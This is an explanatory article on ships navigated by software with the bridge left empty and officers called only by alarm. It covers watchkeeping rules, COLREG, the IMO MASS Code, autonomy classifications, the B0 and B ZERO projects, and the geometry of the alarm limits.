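# Ship navigation in which the crew is called only by alarm

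## How ships are navigated and where automation enters

On almost every merchant ship at sea, an officer stands on the bridge day and night, checking the instruments and watching for other ships. Designers and regulators are now working on an arrangement in which software steers the ship and keeps it clear of traffic while nobody is on the bridge. An alarm calls an officer only when the software detects that the ship has crossed a safety limit, such as the minimum passing distance. A bridge that the crew may leave empty under stated conditions is called a periodically unattended bridge. The crew stays on board, with the officers asleep or at other work within earshot of the alarm.

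In this example, with invented figures, a cargo ship is heading north across open sea at 12 knots (nautical miles an hour) at two in the morning. The bridge is empty, software holds the course, and the officer on call is asleep in a cabin two decks below. The radar picks up a second ship nine miles off on the starboard (right-hand) bow, heading west, also at 12 knots. If neither ship changes course or speed, they will pass about 0.7 miles apart in just over half an hour. The software is set to stay at least one mile from other vessels. Ordinarily it would turn to starboard and pass behind the other ship, but several fishing boats lie on that side, and every course and speed it tries would bring the ship within a mile of another vessel. An alarm sounds in the cabin. The officer climbs to the bridge and, with no prior knowledge of the situation, has to work out what has been developing for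 some minutes.

Ships have had autopilots for about a century, and bridge computers have long calculated passing distances. The new step is to have software choose the turn to avoid a collision with nobody keeping a lookout.

### The people on the bridge

The master, or captain, is responsible for the ship at all times. Because the master cannot navigate around the clock, the deck officers divide the day into watches, commonly of four hours, and the one on duty is the officer of the watch. The international convention on the training, certification and watchkeeping of seafarers (STCW), as reproduced in *STCW Chapter VIII Watch keeping*, requires this officer to navigate the ship safely under the master's general direction and to be physically present on the bridge or in a directly associated place such as the chartroom. An older text of the accompanying STCW Code, from the US National Maritime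 Center, describes the officer as the master's representative, with primary responsibility for safe navigation and for obeying the collision regulations.

The lookout is usually a rating, a seafarer below officer rank, whose job is to watch and listen. Massachusetts Maritime Academy's *STCW Table A-II/4* lists the skills required, which include reporting the approximate bearing of a light, sound signal or other object, following helm orders, and switching between automatic and hand steering. In daylight and good conditions, the officer may be the only lookout. A second person normally joins after dark, so a bridge left empty at night is usually short of two people.

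Waking people when they are needed is an old practice on ships. The officer of the watch works under the master's standing orders and night orders, and must call the master if fog sets in, traffic causes concern or the steering has problems. But the officer who decides to make that call has been keeping watch, and can explain the situation when the master arrives.

### What the instruments supply

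Radar sends out radio pulses and times their echoes, which gives the distance and bearing of anything that reflects them. Tracking an echo for a few minutes also gives the object's course and speed. Radar works in darkness and fog, but rain and steep waves also return echoes, and a small wooden or plastic boat may return almost no echo.

AIS, the automatic identification system, is a radio set that broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed every few seconds and receives the same from other ships. It can identify the ship behind a radar echo and detect ships that a headland hides from radar. It shows only ships with a working set, which many fishing boats and yachts do not carry, and any error in a ship's equipment is included in its broadcast. From 1 January 2028, ships may carry the newer VHF Data Exchange System instead. ABS's *Brief* (2026), a summary by the American ship-classification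 society, counts this among the main regulatory changes of the year.

The electronic chart shows the ship's position, as fixed by satellite, along with the planned route and the surrounding depths, wrecks and buoys. It can sound an alarm when the ship strays from the route or approaches water shallower than a depth the officer has set. Other ships appear on it only if the crew overlays the radar or AIS picture.

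The autopilot moves the rudder to hold a compass heading or, in more advanced versions, to follow the route on the chart. It does not change course to avoid other ships.

On a conventional bridge, the officer combines these partial sources of information with what they can see. An experienced officer who sees a fishing boat's lights where radar shows a slow-moving echo with no AIS signal will interpret that echo differently than if it had a tanker's name beside it.

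A computer judges whether another ship is a danger mainly from two figures. CPA, the closest point of approach, is the smallest distance at which two ships will pass if neither changes course or speed. TCPA is the time left until then. In the night passage, the CPA is 0.7 miles and the TCPA is a little over half an hour. If one of the ships turns ten minutes later at the next corner of its planned route, both figures will be wrong.

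Officers still judge this as they did before radar, by taking repeated compass bearings of the other ship. If the bearing stays almost the same while the distance shrinks, the ships are heading for the same spot. In the example, the bearing shifts by less than four degrees in the first 15 minutes, while the distance falls from nine miles to five. An officer at the window would take that as a warning without needing a computer.

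### Which ship gives way

COLREG, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, determines which ship should move out of the way, which CPA and TCPA do not. In most encounters, one is the give-way ship, which must keep clear, and the other is the stand-on ship, which must hold its course and speed so that the give-way ship can predict where it will be.

When two power-driven ships are crossing with a risk of collision, Rule 15, as worded in Maritime SA's *RULE 11*, requires the ship with the other on its starboard side to keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead. Rule 16 requires it to take early and substantial action. In the example, the northbound ship has the westbound ship to starboard, so it gives way. Had it carried on, it would have crossed about a mile ahead of the westbound ship, which Rule 15 discourages.

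Other encounters have their own rules. An overtaking ship must keep clear of the one it overtakes, according to *COLREG*, a summary by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. Two power-driven ships meeting head-on each turn to starboard. A power-driven ship generally keeps clear of one that is fishing or cannot manoeuvre freely. All these rules apply only while the ships can see each other. In fog, neither ship is entitled to hold its course and speed, and both must go at a safe speed and assess the danger themselves.

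The stand-on ship must hold its course while another ship approaches, but it may act alone as soon as it becomes apparent that the other is not taking appropriate action. It must act once the give-way ship can no longer prevent a collision by its own manoeuvre. COLREG specifies no distance or time for either moment. Officers judge both from the other ship's lights and movements, and sometimes from a radio call, but a program needs a number or some other explicit test.

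Rule 5 of IMO's *COLREG* (2026, the current printed edition) underlies all of this. It requires a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". Whether cameras and microphones can fulfil that duty is legally disputed.

### The engine room at night

The empty bridge is modeled on the engine room, where engineers once stood watch around the clock. On many modern cargo ships, engineers now work there by day and leave at night, when the duty engineer sleeps in a cabin with an alarm panel. Seafarers call such an engine room an unattended machinery space.

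Sensors monitor temperatures, pressures, tank levels, smoke and water in the bilges, the lowest part of the hull. When a reading passes its limit, an alarm sounds in the engine control room and in the duty engineer's cabin. It also sounds on the bridge if the officer of the watch needs to know. If nobody responds within a set time, a further alarm calls the other engineers. If a fault is too dangerous to leave until someone responds, a safety system shuts down the affected machinery automatically. SOLAS, the 1974 convention on the safety of life at sea, sets these conditions and requires the ship to be as safe as one with people in the engine room.

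Under STCW, an engineer in charge of a watch may be on call if he or she can attend the machinery at once, but the navigating officer must be on the bridge or next to it. Supporters of a periodically unattended bridge want to apply the engineers' arrangement there too. Sensors would trigger a call to a cabin when a limit is passed, and a wider call if no one answers. How far the comparison holds is debatable, because the bridge watch involves dealing with other ships as well as the ship's own equipment.

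### The MASS Code

International rules for this kind of navigation are very recent. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) at a session in London from 13 to 22 May 2026. The Code covers both ships without people and single automated functions on ships that have a crew.

A ship is a MASS if autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces functions that the crew on board would otherwise perform, so more automation alone does not make it one. An ordinary autopilot with an officer standing beside it presumably leaves a ship conventional, while software that chooses the turn to avoid a collision when the bridge is empty does not. The word "augments" makes the boundary imprecise. The Code also applies only where the flag state, the country that registers the ship, finds compliance with the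 existing rules impracticable or insufficient.

The Code calls the software in the night passage an autonomous navigation system, meaning a system that can, under specified conditions, navigate the ship without human intervention. IMO divides navigation into four tasks, any or all of which may be autonomous.

| Task | On a conventional bridge | What the MASS Code expects of an autonomous system |
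| --- | --- | --- |
| Voyage planning | An officer draws up the route and the master approves it | It checks or draws up the plan, but cannot use it until the master approves |
| Situational awareness (perceiving what is around the ship, understanding it and foreseeing how it will develop) | The officer and lookout use eyes, ears, radar and AIS | It monitors and analyses the surroundings continuously and predicts what comes next |
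| Avoiding collision and grounding | The officer decides under COLREG and orders the turn | It acts in good time under COLREG, without creating another intolerable risk |
| Following the route | The autopilot steers and the officer checks the position | It keeps within set limits and alerts the master when conditions call for leaving the plan |

A human master remains responsible in every mode of operation and must be on board if anyone else is. People must be able to override the system immediately, by simple means that do not depend on it. For ships run partly or wholly from land, the Code provides for a remote operations centre, from which some or all of the ship's functions can be operated. The alarm may then call an operator at the centre instead of an officer on the ship.

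The Code is not yet mandatory, but IMO has invited governments to apply it from 1 July 2026. It covers cargo ships but not passenger ships, warships or high-speed craft. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026) gives the lower limit as 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume, though IMO encourages governments to apply the Code to smaller vessels as far as practicable.

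A mandatory version is to follow. IMO plans to work on the text in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026). Several delegations thought this unrealistic and proposed 2036 for entry into force, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The committee's working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, accepting that the date may need to be reviewed.

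An experience-building phase will come before the mandatory version, and in it governments and companies are to report how the voluntary Code works on real ships. Shipping Australia's *IMO's autonomous ship code* likens the phase to a stress test. The committee agreed in May to hold it, but its working group ran out of time to discuss how, so IMO asked for proposals for the next session. Japan had already suggested a standard feedback form, and South Korea a three-stage scheme like the one IMO used for its ballast water convention. One view in the debate was that the 2030 date should not take precedence over the quality of the rules.

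That next session is scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's letter of invitation, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). As of 5 December, therefore, the committee has not yet decided what ships will report or in what form. Its draft instructions for the working group include a reporting template and specifications for a shared data repository. For now, the evidence comes from separate national projects, including Japan's MEGURI 2040, whose second stage runs trials with four ships and two remote operations centres.

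## What it means to call a human only by alarm

Reports from the experience-building phase will be hard to compare unless shipowners and governments mean the same thing by an unattended bridge. A bridge can be empty because an operator ashore is steering, because the officer has stepped out briefly, or because software has taken over the watch. Only the third case can count as calling a human by alarm, and only if it meets three conditions. The system must decide what the ship should do and do it without supervision. It must monitor its own limits so that it can detect when a situation is moving beyond them. The human's duty to act must begin with the system's alarm.

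The night passage meets all three conditions. The software could have changed course to avoid traffic without asking anyone, it raised the alarm when it ran out of acceptable courses, and the officer was allowed to sleep until then.

IMO's MASS Code describes most parts of this arrangement, though its definitions contain no name for it. A process counts as autonomous only if someone has designed and verified it to work without human intervention. Each autonomous system has an operational design domain, the conditions under which its makers intend it to work, and should be able to detect whether it is still inside them. The Code's examples of alerts include one for a critical system that "exceeds or is about to exceed" its domain. Only a warning that the system is about to exceed its domain is much use to an officer two decks below the bridge, because an alarm at the boundary itself leaves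 no time to get there.

The third condition is harder to reconcile with the Code. The Code says crew and remote operators should always be "able and prepared to take over", which is difficult if they are asleep, although it also asks for ample time and enough information for them to establish situational awareness. An officer on call has to stay within earshot and fit for work at all times, but the duty to assess the traffic and act on it begins only when the alarm sounds.

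### The nearest alternatives

If the same northbound ship had used decision support, the software would have shown a proposed manoeuvre on a screen, and an officer on the bridge would have ordered or rejected it. Under continuous supervision, the software would have manoeuvred the ship itself while an officer watched and could stop it. That software may be identical to the software used with an empty bridge, but unlike an officer on call, a supervising officer has to notice trouble even when no alarm sounds.

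Remote control concerns where the person is. An operator ashore who steers over a data link does the officer's job from a distance and has to watch just as closely. If the operator is only waiting for an alarm, the ship is not under remote control until the operator answers the alarm and takes over.

A fully autonomous ship has nobody to call, so the software would have had to find its own way past the fishing boats and the westbound ship. In *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023) think merchant ships are unlikely to be run this way, because owners want to change a ship's task mid-voyage, the law will still require a captain with some control, and broken equipment eventually needs a person to restore it. They add that once a company has operators ashore, leaving them the hard cases is usually cheaper than writing software for every case.

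### Why IMO's four degrees do not help

IMO's best-known classification of autonomous ships does not distinguish between these arrangements. IMO drew up four degrees of autonomy for its 2018–2021 review of its conventions, and its *Autonomous shipping* still gives the wording. A degree one ship has automated processes and decision support, with seafarers on board. Degree two and three ships are both controlled from another location, but only degree two ships have seafarers on board. A degree four ship is fully autonomous.

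*Learning to Swim* (2021) points out that the scale combines two things, manning and the mode of control. Going from degree two to degree three removes the crew without changing who steers. The paper presents B ZERO, a project that aims for eight hours without watchkeeping on the bridge.

A periodically unattended bridge would have to go into degree one, which allows some operations to "at times be unsupervised" if seafarers on board are ready to take control. A conventional ship with an autopilot and an officer at the window also belongs there, since the definition does not depend on whether the system can detect its own limits or call anyone. A ship without a crew that navigates by itself and calls an operator ashore is also hard to place. Degree three requires the ship to be controlled from another location, but nobody controls this one for most of the voyage, and its need for an operator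 keeps it out of degree four.

IMO meant its degrees of autonomy as an aid to reviewing the conventions, with no mandatory status, and not as a way to classify conventional ships in service, according to *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, a notice from the marine insurer West P&I. Shahbakhsh (2026), in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, argues that the MASS Code has already moved past the degrees, because one function on a ship can be autonomous while another is under remote control and a third still needs people on board.

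The Code instead calls for a description of each mode of operation that identifies the autonomous functions, the human or software that performs and supervises each one, and where the humans are. The shipowner can therefore describe the night passage as one mode and the approach to port as another, with written criteria for changing between them. This allows a mode in which the crew is called only by alarm, but someone still has to specify what the crew can rely on the alarm to do.

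### Who judges how long the officer can be away

Researchers at SINTEF Ocean, a Norwegian institute, based a classification on that promise. *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) starts from how long the automation can keep the ship safe by itself and distinguishes four degrees.

| Degree of automation | What the system can do alone | Who judges how long the operator may be away |
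| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | It cannot be relied on for any length of time | Nobody, because the operator has to stay at the controls |
| Partial | It can keep the ship safe for a while, but cannot calculate how long | The operator |
| Constrained | It can calculate how long it will cope, and raises the alarm before that time runs out | The system |
| Full | It can handle every expected event | Nobody, because the ship needs no operator |

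They combine the degree of automation with four degrees of human availability. A person may be at the controls continuously, awake but busy with another task, asleep and on call, or not available at all. Some combinations are impossible, such as low automation with a sleeping officer. A ship with an empty bridge on a fine night combines constrained automation with an officer on call. In port, the same ship has low automation and a full bridge team. Calling by alarm is safe only if the time the automation guarantees (the response deadline) is longer than the time the person needs (the maximum response time).

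For an empty bridge, the important distinction is between partial and constrained automation. Under partial automation, an officer crossing a sheltered fjord on automatic control, in good weather and light traffic, may decide that it is safe to leave the controls for several minutes. The system cannot correct that judgement if it is wrong. Under constrained automation, the system predicts whether it is safe to leave, so the officer can go without guessing.

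A constrained system need not steer any better than a partially autonomous one. In an earlier paper by Rødseth, in Lee and Rødseth's *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2018), the two have similar abilities, but the constrained system has programmed limits. He advised against partial autonomy in most cases. Since the operator doesn't know where such a system's limits lie and the system can't detect them, a person has to stay close by, and the shipowner saves no more labour than with simpler automation.

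Limits also make the software easier to test. Some encounters between ships are so rare that no trial will include enough of them. With a limit on the number of ships nearby, or on their distance, a human handles many of these cases, and the software must be shown to work only on the rest. Rødseth conceded that nobody yet knew how easy such limits would be to identify. He also hoped that constrained autonomy would spare operators the problems of supervising a machine for hours, but his team had not studied whether it did.

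The time that a constrained system calculates depends on assumptions about other people's behaviour. As Rødseth and colleagues observe, no system can predict with certainty what the person at the helm of another ship will do in a complex situation. Cautious assumptions cause little trouble when only one ship is in sight on the open ocean, but in a crowded strait they would set off the alarm constantly. With bold assumptions, the calculated time would again be a guess, now made by the software.

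### Whether autonomy has levels

Two of the three SINTEF authors, Rødseth and Wennersberg, later rejected levels altogether. They call automation autonomous when people can trust it to control a process under the given conditions, and not otherwise. Their example is an autopilot that does exactly the same thing in three situations. It is autonomous when the operator knows that there is nothing to hit for a sufficient time ahead. Among obstacles it is merely automatic, because the operator has to keep assessing whether it is still safe. If it is connected to an anti-collision radar that alerts the operator early enough, it is autonomous again until the alert.

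On this view, either the human or the automation is in control at any moment, so an officer knows whether leaving the bridge is allowed, which a number on a scale would not settle. The automation must stay well inside its operational design domain, and the alarm belongs there too, so that the operator has time to take over before the ship reaches the domain's edge. Handing over is then part of normal operation and stays within the operational envelope, which covers the capabilities and limits of the whole ship, including its people. The ship enters a fallback state, which its designers have defined in advance, only if it cannot stay within that envelope.

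But the first autopilot example undermines the scheme. No alarm protects that ship, so its safety depends on the operator knowing that the sea ahead is clear. The 2021 classification would call this partial automation. The yes-or-no definition thus puts the officer who judges the danger in the same class as the officer who relies on an alarm, although the earlier scheme kept them apart.

Trust also comes in degrees. A radar alarm that misses one small boat in ten and an alarm that misses one in ten thousand both alert the operator, but the definition doesn't specify what failure rate justifies trust, leaving that to whoever verifies the system. Rødseth and Wennersberg accept that autonomy can cover different functions under different conditions, and object only to putting those differences on a numerical scale.

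Other researchers and companies have kept their scales. *Levels of autonomy for ships*, a 2022 paper summarising earlier work, distinguishes only full from constrained autonomy and treats the latter as more relevant to ships today. One Sea's *Defining the Levels of Automation* (2022) presents levels as a basis for international rules that could follow the technology step by step. *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping*, from the Norwegian classification society DNV, separates the location of control, the degree of human involvement and the independence of the system. One of its categories is "supervised autonomy", a label that does not by itself specify whether the supervisor is watching or waiting for a call.

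Braga and Fjørtoft (2025), in *MASS operations in port calls*, cite the argument against levels of autonomy but still use four, defining the highest only by reference to the one below it. More usefully, they divide the ship's condition into four states: normal operation, a warning with a request for assistance, a call for direct control, and fallback. An officer responding to an alarm needs to know whether it is a request for assistance or a call for direct control, and the labels "autonomy present" and "autonomy absent" don't make that distinction.

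The yes-or-no test is the right way to decide whether the bridge may be empty, but it works only with a list of the functions and conditions it applies to and a figure for how often the alarm may fail.

A different proposal, *A responsibility-centered approach to defining levels of automation* (2019), defines autonomy by who is responsible rather than by what the machine can do. This definition comes closest to the third condition, since two ships can carry identical equipment and differ only in what their officers must do before the alarm.

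### From MUNIN to B0

Engineers first worked out the idea for ships with no crew. *Constrained Autonomy for a Better Human–Automation Interface* (2021) traces remote control back to a Japanese project of the 1980s and to a floating rocket-launch platform, the L/P Odyssey, which had no one on board during launches from 1999 to 2014. The first large study of uncrewed merchant ships was MUNIN, a European Union project that ran from 2012 to 2015.

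MUNIN's proposed control room assigned each operator up to six ships, with colleagues in a back office to handle complex incidents that the operator could not correct immediately. One person cannot steer six ships at the same time, so each ship had to operate automatically for most of the voyage and alert the operator when it could not.

By 2018 researchers were applying the same reasoning to ships with crews. Rødseth's paper of that year lists a "periodically unmanned bridge", with the crew on call and no operators ashore, and an empty bridge with operators ashore in charge and the crew as backup. Both need constrained autonomy, but they differ in who answers the alarm.

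Also in 2018, the engineering company ABB published *B0*, a detailed proposal by Lehtovaara and Tervo for the crewed version. *B0* first labels the existing ways of staffing a bridge: B3 has an officer, a lookout and a helmsman, B2 has an officer and a lookout on a clear night, and B1 has a lone officer on a clear day. B0 is an empty bridge. The name echoes E0, a label for an engine room that can run unattended, and the engine room has to meet the E0 conditions before anyone may leave the bridge.

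The other conditions require deep, ice-free water, a low sea and good visibility. No ship or object may be within 10 miles in any direction, and the sector ahead, 45 degrees to either side, must be clear as far as the radar can reach. The proposed minimum CPA is one mile. Before leaving the bridge, the officer tests the navigation equipment and the alarms and records the change in the logbook. If a condition is no longer met, the alarm calls the officer, and then the captain if necessary. An engine alarm that ends E0 calls both an engineer and the officer.

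B0 also has a time limit, which Lehtovaara and Tervo calculate by dividing the radar's maximum range by the ship's speed and subtracting an hour for the officer to respond. If the range is 96 miles, the bridge may stay empty for 5.4 hours at 15 knots (96 ÷ 15 − 1) and 8.6 hours at 10 knots.

The formula assumes that nothing on the sea ahead is moving. By the paper's arithmetic, a ship 96 miles off and approaching at 15 knots would arrive after 3 hours 12 minutes. The curve of the earth also hides most ships from radar until they are far closer. So the time limit guarantees a regular check by a human, but protection from traffic depends on the continuous monitoring and the alarm.

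These conditions don't require software that can avoid another ship. An ordinary autopilot could presumably hold the course while the monitoring system watched for a reason to call. B0 is in effect the autopilot with the anti-collision radar and a longer list of conditions, and the machine decides only whether to carry on or sound the alarm. The software in the night passage has a much larger task, because it tries to resolve the encounter first. A B0 officer would get more calls about ships that turn out to be harmless, whereas the officer in the night passage is called less often, and only about situations the software has failed to resolve.

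### Three borderline cases

An officer who dozes off beside an autopilot leaves the ship as unwatched as an empty bridge does, and the two look the same from the westbound ship. This is not calling by alarm, because the autopilot cannot detect traffic, and so cannot detect when help is needed, and because the officer still had a duty to keep watch. The watch alarm goes off if the officer stops responding, but it does not monitor the sea. Switching on the radar's collision warning would bring the case closer to the definition, but nobody would have checked that the warning comes early enough for someone asleep, or relieved the officer of the watch.

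An officer doing paperwork on the bridge is harder to classify. If the officer is expected to look up every few minutes, the automation is partial at best, however good the software is. If the system has approval to navigate alone and the ship's procedures free the officer until it calls, the officer is called only by alarm, despite already being on the bridge. SINTEF's classification covers this case as a person who is awake but busy and needs roughly a minute to switch tasks. The two arrangements would look the same to an observer on the bridge, and an officer who came to trust the software could slip from the first into the second without anyone having approved the change.

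The shore operator with six ships meets the definition if each ship navigates unsupervised and calls when it nears its limits. An operator who is required to check six screens in rotation is supervising them intermittently. If two ships call at once, how soon the operator responds to the second depends on how long the first takes. IMO partly anticipates this in the MASS Code, under which an operator should be able to pass the alerts of selected ships to another workstation, and adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may mean reviewing the assumptions behind that approval.

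## The limits that trigger a call

B ZERO, a German project that aimed for eight hours without a bridge watch, published figures for the limits that would set off its alarm, so readers can check what those limits would do at sea. Fraunhofer CML, a maritime research centre in Hamburg, led the project. It and its partners, including the equipment maker Wärtsilä, the shipowner Bernhard Schulte and Germany's Federal Maritime and Hydrographic Agency, designed the system for an existing ship.

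### How B ZERO chose its limits

The team began by searching the literature for conditions in which software might not navigate safely. *Learning to Swim* reports that six project partners then completed an online questionnaire. Four of them had nautical experience, averaging 14 years at sea, and two still worked as navigators. All the partners discussed the answers in two online workshops and settled on 15 factors, each with a critical state in which the system has to call an officer.

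The limits are therefore the judgement of a small group who were also building the system. According to the paper, they are preliminary and reflect human abilities more than the software's. Five of the 15 factors had no default value when the list appeared in 2021: roll period, pitch period, speed, distance off the planned track, and traffic density. The main limits are below, with distances in nautical miles. The officer can leave the system in control after an evaluation call, but not after a takeover call.

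| What the system monitors | Default limit | Type of call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encounter in which the other ship must give way | CPA of 1.5 miles or less and TCPA of 15 minutes or less | Evaluation |
| Encounter in which the ship itself must give way | CPA of 1.5 miles or less and TCPA of 12 minutes or less | Evaluation |
| Traffic density | "Heavy traffic", still to be defined | Takeover |
| Lost radar target | An echo disappears within 12 miles and there is no AIS signal from it | Evaluation |
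| Wind | Force 8 (a gale) or more | Takeover |
| Visibility | 3 miles or less | Evaluation |
| Water under the keel | 50 metres or less | Takeover |
| Water under the keel compared with the estimate | 70% of the estimate or less | Evaluation |
| Ship's motion | Roll of 10 degrees or pitch of 25 degrees | Evaluation |
| Timekeeping | 15 minutes or more off schedule at the next waypoint | Takeover |
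| Equipment | Failure of any one of 12 systems, including radar, AIS, GPS, propulsion and steering gear | Takeover |
| Waters marked unsuitable | 12 minutes away or less | Takeover |

Some of these limits have little to do with immediate danger. A ship that reaches 10 metres below the surface is in no danger of grounding in 55 metres of water, yet the first depth limit would end unattended navigation there, and so would rule it out in most of the southern North Sea. The second depth limit checks the ship's information. If the water is much shallower than expected, the chart or the system's estimate of the ship's position may be wrong.

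The lost-target limit covers echoes that vanish from the radar. An echo that vanishes a few miles off may have come from a wave, or from a small boat that the waves now hide. Without an AIS signal, the software cannot tell which it was, but an officer with binoculars might.

Other entries are harder to defend. The officer must take over if the ship is 15 minutes late at a waypoint, but only has to evaluate the situation if a ship is on a collision course. The paper gives no reason for this ranking. The visibility limit conflicts with a later passage, which restricts B ZERO to winds up to force 8 and waves up to six metres but leaves visibility unrestricted. The team also did not yet know how the ship would measure visibility, and without that measurement the limit cannot set off an alarm.

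### Evaluation, takeover and scheduled handover

After an evaluation call, the officer comes to the bridge and reviews the situation and the manoeuvres the software proposes. The officer may select one and leave the system in control, or take the watch. After a takeover call, the officer must take control immediately. The ship is therefore always inside its limits, outside them, or in an unclear situation that a human has to judge.

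These labels describe what the officer may do on arrival, but are a poor guide to how quickly the officer must get there. A rising gale usually gives hours of warning, yet it triggers a takeover call. An encounter with a TCPA of 12 minutes triggers only an evaluation call, though a collision may follow if nobody comes. A shipowner who copied B ZERO's scheme would need a separate way to show how urgent each call is.

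Some handovers need no alarm, because the officer can foresee them when planning the voyage. B ZERO's planners mark each part of the route as suitable or unsuitable for autonomous navigation and attach the labels to waypoints. The unsuitable parts are all shallow and dangerous areas, areas where the planners expect bad weather, and areas covered by a vessel traffic service (a shore station that monitors and organises shipping). The system must hand over the watch before the ship enters any of these areas, and also after eight hours.

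*Modelling the Processes of Taking Over the Watch*, by Hochgeschurz, Dalinger and Motz, bases the scheduled handover on an ordinary change of watch. The officer reads the master's orders, works through the checklists and then takes control. If the software is in the middle of a manoeuvre, the handover waits. The paper bases the unexpected call on an officer summoning the master. The person arriving takes control early and leaves most of the formalities until the danger is over.

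These models are based partly on interviews with four officers, each with at least 12 years' experience, two of whom had also served as masters. The officers said they most often had to call the master for critical encounters with a ship that was supposed to give way. The first row of the table is therefore the closest to existing practice.

The limits also differ in how much warning they give. The system can predict a close encounter or arrival at a marked waypoint, but it detects a radar failure only once the radar has failed, and the wind limit as published refers to the current wind. Marking areas of forecast bad weather partly makes up for this lack of warning, provided the forecast is right.

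### Calculating CPA and TCPA

The two figures come from simple geometry. Let **r** be the position of the other ship as seen from one's own, and **v** its velocity minus one's own velocity. If neither ship changes course or speed, their distance after a time t is |**r** + t**v**|. Its square is smallest when 2(**r** · **v**) + 2t|**v**|² equals zero, which gives

TCPA = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

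CPA = |**r** + TCPA **v**|

The dot stands for the product of the two eastward components plus the product of the two northward components. A negative TCPA means the ships have already passed their closest point.

In the night passage, the westbound ship is 6.85 miles east and 5.85 miles north of the northbound one. Both ships move at 12 knots, so **v** is 12 knots westward and 12 knots southward, a relative speed of 17 knots. **r** · **v** is −152.4 and |**v**|² is 288, so TCPA is 0.53 hours, or 32 minutes. The CPA is 0.7 miles.

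How far away the other ship is when an alarm sounds depends heavily on relative speed. For a given CPA and TCPA, the distance is

√(CPA² + (relative speed × TCPA)²)

Suppose an alarm sounds when another ship is due to pass within one mile in the next 12 minutes, and two ships are on course to pass exactly one mile apart. If they are meeting head-on at a combined 30 knots, they will cover six miles in that time, so they are √(1² + 6²), or about 6.1 miles, apart when the alarm sounds. If one is overtaking the other at a relative speed of three knots, it gains only 0.6 miles in 12 minutes, so the distance is √(1² + 0.6²), or about 1.2 miles.

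Both alarms leave the officer 12 minutes. In the head-on case, the other ship is still some miles off and approaching fast when the officer arrives. In the overtaking case, the two ships have already been within 1.5 miles of each other for ten minutes, and a small turn or a steering fault on either could make them collide well before the predicted time. In the extreme case, two ships run side by side at the same speed, half a mile apart. Their relative speed is zero, so the formula for TCPA divides by zero, and an alarm that depends on TCPA may never sound.

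The inputs are imprecise too. In *COLREG 2* (2023), a Swedish simulator study, Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom note that the performance standard for radar tracking allows an error of 0.3 miles in CPA, at 95% probability. The error can be much larger if the ship is moving about in the waves or the other ship is turning. A displayed CPA of 1.7 miles, just outside B ZERO's limit, may actually be 1.4 miles.

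Under B ZERO's limits, the software must also know which ship has to give way, because that determines whether the call comes at 15 minutes or at 12. The paper does not explain the difference. A plausible reason is that a ship which has to give way can still resolve the encounter itself, while the stand-on ship depends on the other ship to act. *COLREG 2* shows how software can get the roles wrong. COLREG refers to a ship's heading and its speed through the water, but AIS also broadcasts its movement over the ground. In a strong current these differ, so a head-on encounter may look like a crossing.

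Later papers by people connected to the project address this problem. *On the implementation of a rule-based system to perform assessment of COLREGs* breaks an encounter into simple statements about how two ships are situated relative to each other, then uses sets of rules to find which parts of COLREG apply. In *Perform assessment of COLREGs onboard a maritime autonomous surface ship*, Koch, Constapel and Burmeister (2024) added the geometry of narrow channels and of traffic separation schemes, where ships follow marked lanes. This allowed the software to resolve encounters that had been ambiguous.

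### When the software should already have acted

A call 12 minutes before the closest point of approach is late by the standards of ordinary navigation. Weber and colleagues cite an analysis of 13 days of AIS data from Norwegian waters, in which ships took avoiding action on average 18 to 20 minutes before that point. The times varied widely, but an average officer would have turned six to eight minutes before B ZERO's alarm. *Learning to Swim* states that the software should prevent such a situation from arising. The alarm therefore means that the software has failed to prevent it or that the other ship has not acted as it should.

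The ships in the Norwegian data passed each other at 0.6 miles on average. The limit for a call is 1.5 miles, so if B ZERO's software allowed passes at 0.6 miles, ordinary encounters would repeatedly set off the alarm. The software has to aim to pass at more than 1.5 miles, and to act before the alarm is due. Whoever sets the limit for the manoeuvre therefore has to set it together with the limit for the call.

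In the night passage the two were the same, and the alarm sounded when no acceptable course was left. B ZERO's published list contains no such trigger. Under its limits, the officer would have slept until the TCPA fell to 12 minutes, when the westbound ship was about 3.5 miles away, even if the software had run out of acceptable courses much earlier. Any list of triggers should include "no acceptable manoeuvre found", because it is the earliest sign that the software cannot solve the problem alone.

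### A zone to keep clear

A time limit gives poor protection at low relative speeds, so many designers add a distance limit, a zone around the ship that other vessels and objects should not enter. Researchers have called this zone a ship domain since the 1970s and have derived its size from observed traffic, expert opinion and AIS records.

The zone is usually longer ahead than astern, because the ship is moving into the water ahead of it. It may also be wider to starboard than to port. Weber and colleagues used a Wärtsilä decision-support program called AIM. Its default zone for a 20-knot container feeder in open water extends 0.37 miles ahead, 0.27 to starboard, 0.18 to port and 0.09 astern. B ZERO's CPA limit amounts to a circle with a radius of 1.5 miles, which extends four times as far ahead as AIM's zone and more than sixteen times as far astern.

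AIM predicts whether another ship will enter the zone, and responds when the TCPA falls below a set value. An alarm that sounded only once the ship was inside would be of little use. The zone replaces the single passing distance, but the time limit stays. A zone can also be used for a second alarm that sounds whenever a ship comes too close, whatever the TCPA. That alarm would cover the two ships running side by side.

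No one has found a zone that suits all waters. The right size depends on the type of encounter, the ships, the weather, the depth of water and how busy the area is. Weber and colleagues point out that zones drawn from AIS data show how close ships came in the end, but not when anyone decided to act.

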